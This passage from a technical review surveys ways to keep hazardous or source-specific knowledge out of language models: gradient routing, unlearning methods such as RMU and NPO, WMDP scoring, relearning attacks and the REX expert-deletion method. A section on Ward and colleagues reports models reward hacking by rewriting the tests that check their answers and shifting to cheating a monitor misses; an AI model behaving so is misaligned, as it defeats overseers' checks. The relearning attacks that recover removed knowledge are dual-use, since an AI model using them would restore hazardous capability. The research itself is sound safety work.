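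Shilov and colleagues then ran a relearning test, fine-tuning each model until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. SGTM and the strict filter each took 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of the biology in the original training data. The weak filter took 85 million, while RMU, an unlearning method that alters a finished model, took only 13 million. When the SGTM and weak-filter models started equally good at general knowledge, SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the removal was probably superficial.

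A separate test measured how much an SGTM model learns from hazardous text that the labels missed. The researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the *leakage* was 965,000 / 144 million, or 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. SGTM's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

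The same experiment gave direct evidence of absorption. When the researchers ran unlabelled Spanish text through a trained model and measured the gradients, the forget weights received much larger updates relative to their size than the retain weights.

SGTM is less useful for a developer who also wants a version of the model that knows the subject. Even with the forget weights switched on, the Wikipedia model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, so it had never become good at biology. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights reduced this penalty to 30%, but the penalty after removing the forget weights also fell, to 88%.

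### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to serve both purposes. The model should be good at a hazardous subject when its module is on and bad at it when the module is off. Each feed-forward layer has a large *core* and several small *auxiliary modules*, one for each hazardous subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

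where $E_1$ is the core and the other $E_i$ are the modules. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. There is no learned router. During training the labels set the switches, and afterwards the developer does.

Training treats the two kinds of text differently:

- **Text on a hazardous subject.** The core and that subject's module predict the text together. The module always learns from it. The core, along with the attention weights and everything else that is shared, learns from it only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.
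- **General text.** The core always predicts the text and learns from it. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the program also switches on one module at random, which then learns from the text too.

In the main experiment, $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5 and $p_{\text{cr}}$ was 0.2. About half the batches of virology text therefore changed the core as well as the virology module. With four modules, each was included in about one in 20 general batches.

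Random activation of the modules addresses a problem described in *Memorization Sinks*. When researchers masked gradients to confine repeated passages to chosen neurons, the other neurons came to depend on them, and deleting the chosen neurons made the model worse at ordinary text. In GRAM, the core has to predict general text both with and without a module, so it can't rely on any one module.

Since $p_{\text{as}}$ is above zero, GRAM can't match FlexOlmo's exact guarantee of removal. Setting $p_{\text{as}}$ to zero would not be enough, because on some general batches a module trained on virology helps make the prediction, which affects the errors that the core learns from. Researchers therefore have to measure whether GRAM behaves like a model that never saw the excluded data.

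### What a compute ratio means

Roland and colleagues measure performance with the *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, recording its loss on each subject as training proceeds, and fit a curve $L(s)$ to the loss at step $s$. The compute ratio of another model is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where $\ell$ is a model's final loss on the subject and $L^{-1}$ gives the step at which the ordinary model had that loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and the other model is as good at virology as the ordinary one was at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.60.

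A ratio of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the virology knowledge remains, because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later on. If the ordinary model's loss at step $s$ is proportional to $s^{-0.1}$ and ends at 2.50, its loss at step 6,000 was $2.50 \times 0.6^{-0.1}$, or about 2.63. The ratio then corresponds to a difference of only 0.13 in average loss.

A serious loss of knowledge could still produce that small average, because most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which the core predicts well with or without the module. When Roland and colleagues looked at individual tokens in a few sentences, the increase in loss was mainly on specialised terms such as "latency" and "viral". If one token in 20 accounted for the whole 0.13 increase, the loss on those tokens would rise by about 2.6, and the model would give them roughly a fourteenth of their former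 probability.

The ratio is easiest to interpret next to that of a model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues made this comparison first on children's stories, using a model with 26 million parameters and treating four of the 48 story topics as subjects to switch on and off. The comparison included MaxEnt, an unlearning method, and LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model:

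| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that had never trained on a topic still scored 0.78 on it, because it could learn most of what it needed to predict those stories from stories on other topics. GRAM's score of 0.77 is therefore close to ideal. LoRA scored lower on removed topics partly because it is worse at predicting stories in general.

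In one example, the models continued a story about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. The ordinary model wrote about a spaceship landing in his backyard. GRAM with the alien module off wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also introduced a robot.

On the same stories, middle values of both probabilities worked best. Raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the score from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics that GRAM was supposed to keep, but it also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off and 0.87 with one on. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 1, the core depended on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them.

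### Four subjects in one model

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had their own module and about 40 million tokens of training data. Lisp stood in for a specialised or proprietary body of code. The general data included papers on other topics in the same format as the hazardous ones, so that a module could not appear to work merely by learning that format.

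Roland and colleagues tested five capability profiles: the core alone and the core with each of the four modules. Filtering required five separately trained models, while GRAM used one. GRAM closely matched the filtered models on general text and on both the kept and removed subjects. After fine-tuning on a removed subject, GRAM and the filtered models still performed well below the ordinary model, but MaxEnt recovered most of its lost performance.

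The attacker in this relearning test had only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of the subject's training data, though fine-tuning could repeat them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data, even in filtered models. Somebody with GRAM's weights could download far more virology text. The test shows that GRAM resists a small attack about as well as filtering does, but not how much data a determined attacker would need.

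The filtered models are an easier standard to meet than models trained without any virology would be. The virology module trained on research papers, while the core trained on general web text, which presumably includes many pages about viruses. Roland and colleagues also accept that clean separation may be impossible when a hazardous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

These results are all measurements of loss. Neither Roland and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues report scores on WMDP, and Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for such tests to be informative. A model with higher loss on virology papers is probably also worse at answering virology questions or helping in a laboratory, but the loss does not show how much worse.

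#### The comparison with LoRA

LoRA adapters were nearly as good as GRAM in this experiment, and they have the advantage of a guarantee that GRAM lacks. The developer trains an ordinary model on the general data alone, freezes its weights, and trains one adapter for each hazardous subject. If the data is labeled correctly, removing an adapter leaves exactly the model that existed before, which never trained on the hazardous text. FlexOlmo gives the same kind of guarantee.

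The small amount of hazardous text also suited LoRA. Roland and colleagues suspect that adapters lack the capacity to learn a subject from much more data. The form of the added weights seems to matter less than when they are trained, since the results hardly changed when the researchers built GRAM with adapters instead of modules in a 100-million-parameter model.

GRAM worked better than LoRA adapters when several subjects were on at once. With all four modules on, it did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, even though training had never switched on all four together. Summing four LoRA adapters made the model worse at every subject.

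One GRAM model is meant to offer all $2^4 = 16$ profiles that four modules allow. The published tests cover only the profiles with no modules, one module or all four, so it is an assumption that the ten profiles with two or three modules also work.

In a further test on stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules to 20, enough for about a million profiles. Scores on general stories and retained topics stayed at around 0.9. Scores on removed topics rose somewhat with the number of modules, within a range of 0.65 to 0.74, perhaps because the researchers divided a fixed amount of text among more topics.

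### When half the labels are missing

The GRAM experiments described so far assumed that every label was correct. Roland and colleagues also trained 400-million-parameter models after removing the labels from half the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM switched on every module for that half and updated all the weights.

With all four modules off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the hazardous subjects was 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. This is the strongest case for GRAM, because developers should expect missing labels. A filtered model still learns virology from an unlabelled virology paper, whereas GRAM's modules seem to absorb much of that knowledge.

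Switching off all four modules at once shows that the knowledge had largely stayed out of the core, but not that each subject was confined to its own module. Some virology could have ended up in the nuclear physics module, for example, and a customer allowed only nuclear physics would then have access to it.

The researchers also removed labels at random, whereas real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that describe a hazardous method in everyday words. The labelled documents would then be poor examples of the ones the classifier missed. The Wikipedia test is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier.

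Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, where they aimed to remove cheating instead of knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model can cheat by exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn rewards. When a monitor caught an example of cheating, the researchers routed it to a removable set of weights. In one toy task, a very small model earned extra reward for adding certain words to its answers. The monitor caught "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but always missed "indeed".

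Across six such tasks, removing the extra weights suppressed the forms of cheating that the monitor had missed as well as those it had detected. The researchers also penalised detected cheating in the version of the model they meant to keep, so routing may not explain the whole effect. Also, words with the same purpose are more alike than two documents on different areas of virology.

### Does it work in larger models?

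Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, which means removal put larger models further behind an ordinary model of the same size. One likely reason is that small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more of what is specific to virology.

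That trend is relative to the unrestricted version of each model. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues point out in their summary. A developer who worries about what a model can do therefore can't conclude that removal becomes safer with size.

Resistance to relearning also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because the attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens. That was about 22% of a subject's training data for the smallest model and only 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this would make relearning look harder at larger sizes.

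The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. The researchers attribute this to changing how they combined gradients from small batches without adjusting how often the hazardous text appeared. The most capable models are also far larger than 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues said in July 2026 that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not applied GRAM to its production models.

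### Separating individual documents

GRAM needs a module for every subject, which would be impractical for millions of documents. *Memorization Sinks* offers a version for individual documents. Each layer has shared neurons, which learn from everything, and a pool of *sink* neurons. Each repeated passage switches on only its own fixed set of sink neurons.

The shared neurons learn some of a passage, but training on other text overwrites much of it before the passage appears again. That training interferes less with the passage's sinks, so they retain more of the passage. Once the sinks can predict it, the shared neurons have little left to learn from it. This resembles absorption, except that the sinks store what is specific to one text rather than what is common to a subject.

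In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed more than half the gap in loss between repeated passages and new ones. The method still worked when up to 10% of the passage labels were wrong.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extended the idea from repeated passages to sources. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determined which 100 sinks it used. Two articles therefore shared an average of 1.25 sinks per layer (100 × 100 / 8,000).

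To exclude an article, the system replaces that article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model then lost the facts that only the excluded article contained and kept those that other articles repeated, much like a model retrained without it. Two unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. On four general tests, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

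Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, fine-tuning undid an unlearning method within ten steps.

This design works better for excluding a source than a subject, because the shared neurons learn any fact that many articles state. A developer can define all the virology articles as one source, but only before training. Excluding material that doesn't match a predefined source remains an open problem.

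The design also works better for a provider than for somebody releasing weights. Choosing different sinks leaves the excluded article in the network, and anyone with the weights and the title can work out which sinks to switch back on. Deleting the article permanently means setting its sinks to zero, which removes 1.25% of the pool. Since the selections overlap at random, deleting 100 articles would leave about $0.9875^{100}$, or 28%, of the pool, so the remaining articles would lose most of their sinks too.

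### After pretraining

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would preserve the separation between core and modules, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for sinks. It might not, since Morrison and colleagues found that some post-training works only if shared weights change. If the core can change and the training examples include virology questions, the core could learn some of the virology that pretraining had kept out of it.

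Ward and colleagues show that gradient routing can work during later training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. Their monitor caught only the simplest form of cheating. When they penalised what the monitor caught, the model switched to a form the monitor missed and cheated on about 26% of puzzles. When they used routing instead and then deleted the removable weights, the model almost never cheated, and it still became better at solving the puzzles. This is encouraging for confining what a model learns at that stage, but they did not test whether modules formed in pretraining survive later training.

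A developer also cannot apply SGTM or GRAM to a model that has already finished pretraining. Routing controls which weights new text can change, but according to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, it does nothing about the knowledge already in the original weights.

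## Can a source's knowledge be taken out of a model that is already trained?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the forget set. For existing models, it is the main alternative to gates that leave the weights intact. Unlearning alone doesn't let anyone choose exclusions at inference time, because each run produces one model with a fixed set of exclusions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a provider could offer two capability profiles by serving an unlearned model to the public and the original model to approved users such as virologists.

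### Training in reverse

The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set $F$ instead of lowering it. Written as a quantity to minimise, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{d \in F}\,[\mathcal{L}(d)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over documents. This looks like undoing the original training, but it doesn't retrace the same steps. The document originally changed weights that had different values at the time, and later training built on the result. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path and leaves its internal representations largely intact.

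Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The factor of $(1-p)$ in each token's gradient grows towards 1 as the model forgets, so the push is strongest on tokens the model can no longer predict. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) reports that the model can also lose related abilities and often ends up writing gibberish.

*Gradient difference* tries to limit the damage by adding the ordinary loss on a retain set $R$, with a weight $\alpha$:

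$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{d \in F}\,[\mathcal{L}(d)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d \in R}\,[\mathcal{L}(d)]$$

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) makes the push fade as the model forgets. It compares the current loss on a document with the original model's loss on it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{d \in F}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathcal{L}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}(d))\big)\big]$$

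Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades. At the start, the two losses are equal and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. If $\beta$ is 1, then once the loss has risen by 2, the model gives each token about a seventh of its former probability on average, and the push has fallen to 24% of its initial strength. After a rise of 5, the push has fallen to about 1%. Developers usually add the retain term to NPO too.

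All three methods target the exact words in the forget set. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that lowering the probability of chosen words doesn't control which other words become more likely. A model trained not to say that "bats" carry the invented Tarn virus might say "flying foxes" instead, or make up an answer.

A developer who wants to exclude only the research station's newsletter has the opposite problem. The model should still answer "bats", because the textbook also contains that fact, but gradient ascent on the newsletter lowers the probability of "bats" regardless of where the model learned it. Putting the textbook in the retain set may protect the answer, but the developer would have to find the other documents that support each shared fact. Ghosal and colleagues saw unlearning cause this kind of damage in their Wikipedia test.

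### Scrambling the internal states

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's hidden states instead of targeting particular words. The developer picks one early layer and draws a random direction $u$, which stays fixed. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in R}\,\lVert h(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t) \rVert^2$$

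where $h(t)$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $h_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is the original model's hidden state there, and $c$ sets how far to push. The first term pulls every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the hidden states for general text where they were. If the first term reached zero, the later layers would have no way to tell a question about anthrax from one about smallpox.

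Li and colleagues tested a version called CUT, which calculates the direction instead of drawing it at random. It subtracts the model's hidden state for a prompt describing an expert in a hazardous topic from its hidden state for a prompt describing a novice. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered the score on the biology part of WMDP (WMDP-Bio) from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes RMU for pushing hidden states without regard to which features they share with harmless subjects.

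*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* compares the methods on Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, with hazardous biology as the subject to remove:

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | GSM8K (word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 77.4% | 83.6% |
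| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

Gradient ascent badly damaged the model, while gradient difference and NPO removed little of the targeted knowledge. The ranking of methods varies between models. On Gemma 4, gradient difference lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 28.6%, slightly below RMU's 29.2%, but it also cut the GSM8K score from 71.4% to 40.5%.

### What a WMDP score measures

WMDP consists of about 4,000 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which Li and colleagues had experts write at a cost of over $200,000. Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the experts asked about the precursors and components of that knowledge and about closely related topics. A developer wants a score close to 25%, which is what guessing would produce, but gradient ascent reached that score by leaving the model unable to do much of anything.

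To check whether these questions are a reasonable proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

They argue that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. This reasoning holds for a model that never learned the subject. But after unlearning, a model can get a low score because something blocks it from using knowledge it still has. The test records only which of the letters A to D the model rates most likely, so it can't distinguish blocked knowledge from missing knowledge.

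To look for blocked knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the CUT model's hidden states, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also searched automatically for text that would make a 34-billion-parameter model reveal one biology answer and one cybersecurity answer. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. However, such classifiers can miss knowledge that is in the weights but doesn't reach the hidden states. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that the classifiers also fail on RMU models, even though people have extracted hazardous answers from those models with hand-written prompts.

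### Hidden knowledge comes back

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained TOFU's invented facts when fine-tuned on them. But this fine-tuning also teaches the facts again, so even a model that had never seen them would show some of the same gain.

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by fine-tuning the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others that can't be guessed from them. Knowing the year of one historical event, for example, is very little help in guessing the year of another. They unlearned both groups of facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. If the model can then answer the 157 questions again, the answers must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

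Retraining brought the answers back. For knowledge from pretraining, models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. As a check, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays it hadn't seen, not far above guessing.

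When Deeb and Roger made RMU stronger, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material, even when the model's accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%. The recovery is therefore probably not fully explained by developers keeping the unlearning gentle to protect the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger also tried RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and recovered the knowledge after a wider search for suitable training settings.

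The results were different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though still high after RMU. In benchmarks such as TOFU, the model also learns invented facts through fine-tuning, so a method that seems to remove them may only hide facts learned in pretraining. The birthday result comes from a single dataset, however.

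*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the quick recovery. A model's hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Unlearning mostly changes the directions with the most variation, and fine-tuning restores those same directions first. The recovery after RMU also has a simpler explanation. The RMU run on Qwen3.5 changed only three of the model's 40 layers and left the original weights in the other 37, so fine-tuning probably only had to give those layers usable input again.

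Shankar and colleagues distinguish suppressing an answer from weakening the internal representation behind it, and both from true forgetting, which means matching a model that never saw the source. None of the methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting.

### Do the methods change the right weights?

A method that hides knowledge may be changing weights that have little to do with storing it. This is hard to test in an ordinary model because nobody knows where a given fact is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew where the knowledge was stored.

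The researchers continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups. In most of the network, text about each group could change only a random 5% of the weights assigned to that group. Three groups then became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

Boglioni and colleagues tried three methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose parts of the network and edit only those. As a reference, they also ran gradient difference on exactly the weights where they had put the forget set. They scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set weight showed more signs of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means the method did no better than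 chance.

These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | Tokens of the addresses still predicted correctly | Location score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
| Gradient difference on the known weights | 1.6% | 0.915 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses, but it changed the weights that stored them barely more than other weights. It also damaged the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering its MMLU score by 25 to 31 points depending on the type of personal detail being forgotten.

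The method in the last row has a high location score because the researchers told it which weights to change. To test whether this made the forgetting last, they fine-tuned every model on the details of other invented people and then asked for the forgotten details 200 times. Many email addresses reappeared after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest when unlearning had used the known weights. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO held up just as well as gradient difference on the known weights. Changing the right weights seems to help, but other factors must matter too.

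LACUNA's storage is also artificial, because it puts the facts in randomly scattered weights, and real training may spread a fact much more widely. AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change only certain parts of the network, so neither could have reached all the designated weights. But their location scores were no better within the parts they could change. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers confine sensitive material to known weights during training instead of looking for it afterwards.

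### Moving the knowledge before deleting it

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tries to do this for a model that has already finished pretraining. It adds new experts to a mixture of experts, moves hazardous knowledge towards them, and then deletes them. For hazardous biology in Qwen3.5, which has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, the procedure is as follows:

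1. **Add experts.** Software counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference, along with their router rows. It then scales the eight originals down by half, so that they compete less with their copies.
2. **Train the two groups separately.** Hazardous text may change only the new experts, and general text may change only the original ones. The software also bars the new experts from processing general text, so the original experts have to manage without them. The router learns from both kinds of text, and everything else, including attention, stays frozen.
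3. **Steer the router.** Two extra losses, described below, send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
4. **Delete the new experts.** The developer removes them and their router rows, but keeps a copy.
5. **Clean up.** A light round of RMU suppresses hazardous knowledge that is still in the remaining experts.
6. **Put the new experts back and post-train.** The complete model goes through ordinary fine-tuning. The router should send anything related to the hazardous subject to the new experts, so that they absorb most of what the model learns about it.
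7. **Delete the new experts again.** The result is the public model. Authorised users get the complete version.

One of the extra losses concerns how much of the routing weight goes to the new experts. If $\bar z$ is their average share, the penalty is

$$\lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - \bar z)\ \text{ on hazardous text}, \qquad \lambda_s \max(0,\ \bar z - \tau_s)\ \text{ on general text}$$

For Qwen3.5, $\tau_h$ is 0.75 and $\lambda_h$ is 6. If the new experts receive only 40% of the weight on a batch of hazardous text, the penalty is 6 × 0.35 = 2.1. On general text, the penalty begins when the new experts' share exceeds 2%. The other loss affects which experts the router picks. The model uses eight experts per token, so on general text the highest score among the new experts must be at least 0.1 below the eighth-highest score among the original ones.

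"Relocating" slightly overstates what happened. In four of the six experiments, including this one, the new experts' own weights didn't change during the separate training, so they remained copies of the originals with a little random noise. The router changed, and so did the original experts, which the team weakened and then trained on general text.

The procedure did shift the routing of hazardous text toward the new experts. Across the three models, their share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% on hazardous biology and from 15–22% to 35–47% on cybersecurity. The procedure also takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the separate training for biology in Qwen3.5 used 273 million tokens.

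### How much of the removal survives fine-tuning

The team applied REX to Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, with biology and cybersecurity in separate experiments. They then gave every model the same ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. The share of the removal that survives is

$$\frac{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{before}}}$$

where $W$ is the WMDP score of the original model or of the treated model before or after fine-tuning. On biology, Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% originally, 32.4% after REX, and 42.8% after fine-tuning, so REX kept 40.4 / 50.8, or about 80%, of its removal. With RMU, the score went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%, so RMU kept only 4.9 / 39.1, or about 13%.

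| Model and subject | Original | REX, before → after | REX kept | RMU, before → after | RMU kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 80% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 13% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 53% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 83% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.2% → 27.3% | 103% | 27.5% → 40.6% | 56% |
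| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 26.3% → 29.8% | 89% | 35.7% → 51.2% | 33% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 29.4% → 34.0% | 79% | 26.8% → 35.7% | 63% |

REX did better than RMU in all six cases, but its result for biology in Intern-S2, 55.0%, was much weaker than the others. That model had regained almost half of what it lost.

The comparison also favours REX because the new experts were in place while the REX model was being fine-tuned, and the team deleted them afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. Any further fine-tuning will change the remaining weights.

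In a control experiment closer to that situation, the team fine-tuned the cleaned-up model without putting the new experts back. Its biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0% on Qwen3.5, from 29.6% to 64.6% on Intern-S2, and from 33.6% to 55.7% on Gemma 4. This is still better than RMU, but only 35% to 51% of the removal survived. These numbers are more relevant than the 80% for a developer who plans to release the weights.

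The control also suggests that, in two of the models, fine-tuning may have undone REX's RMU cleanup but not the effect of deleting the new experts. Deletion without the cleanup left Qwen3.5 at 62.9% and Intern-S2 at 64.3%, almost exactly where the cleaned-up models ended after fine-tuning. Gemma 4 doesn't fit this pattern, because deletion alone left it at 70.2%, well above the 55.7% it scored after cleanup and fine-tuning.

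### What the deletion takes with it

Deleting any large group of experts might lower a model's scores, so the team tested whether the choice of experts mattered. They deleted eight random original experts from every layer of the Intern-S2 biology model before the cleanup, and repeated this with five random selections. The WMDP-Bio score fell from 79.4% to an average of 78.9%, whereas deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases, so the new experts contributed something specific to the hazardous subject.

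Deletion also damaged the models' knowledge of related but harmless subjects. After deletion and cleanup, Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on all the other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. The other two models lost 20 to 22 points on the same ten subjects. Fine-tuning recovered some of this loss, raising Qwen3.5's accuracy to 72.8%.

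RMU alone did far less damage to the neighbouring subjects. When the team applied the same RMU cleanup to the original Intern-S2, the model scored 85.8% on those subjects, compared with 68.2% for REX. They take this as a sign that RMU only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions and leaves the related knowledge in place. That may be right, but a medical school would still prefer the RMU model because it can answer more questions on the neighbouring subjects.

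A provider that keeps the model on its own servers need not impose this loss on every user. The team found that blocking the router from using the new experts gave almost the same scores as deleting them, in the two cases where they tested both. The provider could therefore serve the public and authorised users from one set of weights, switching the new experts on or off for each request. With its new experts switched on, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on WMDP-Bio, close to the original model's score.

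### What the tests leave open

The fine-tuning data was a general mixture of instructions from which the team had removed the life-science material. They report no test of fine-tuning the public model on hazardous text, which an attacker would probably do. They also used only one learning rate and one random seed, whereas Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and kept the one that recovered the most. A similar search might recover more from REX.

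All the measurements of hazardous knowledge are multiple-choice scores. On biology, the fine-tuned public version of Qwen3.5 still had about 31% of the original model's advantage over guessing. The scores don't show whether that is enough to help someone carry out a laboratory procedure, or whether the model would give more hazardous information in a written answer than in a multiple-choice one.

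REX has also been tested only on subjects, not on individual sources. It chooses which experts to copy by comparing how often the router uses them for hazardous text and for general text. The router would probably use almost the same experts for two newspapers that cover the same events in the same language, so REX would have little difference to work with. Even if it could separate them, the new experts would also hold facts that the other newspaper had reported, which a model that excludes only one newspaper should keep.

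## Can excluded knowledge return by another route?

An exclusion method can at best match a model that never saw the source, and even that model may know what the source contained or learn it later. Other documents may state the same facts, and the developer may have overlooked some documents it meant to remove. The model may also infer a missing fact from related ones, or a user may paste it into the prompt. These count as leakage only if the aim is to exclude a hazardous subject rather than a particular source.

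*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of such models so far. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the text. For the others, a filter first removed biology documents that might help someone build a weapon.

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It flags any document that contains at least two of them, which is the case for about 8.4% of the web pages in the main corpus. The strong version drops every flagged document. The weak version does the same for most of training, but in the final stage, which is richer in scientific papers, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and lets nearly half of them through. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute,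 even when the classifier checked flagged documents in every stage.

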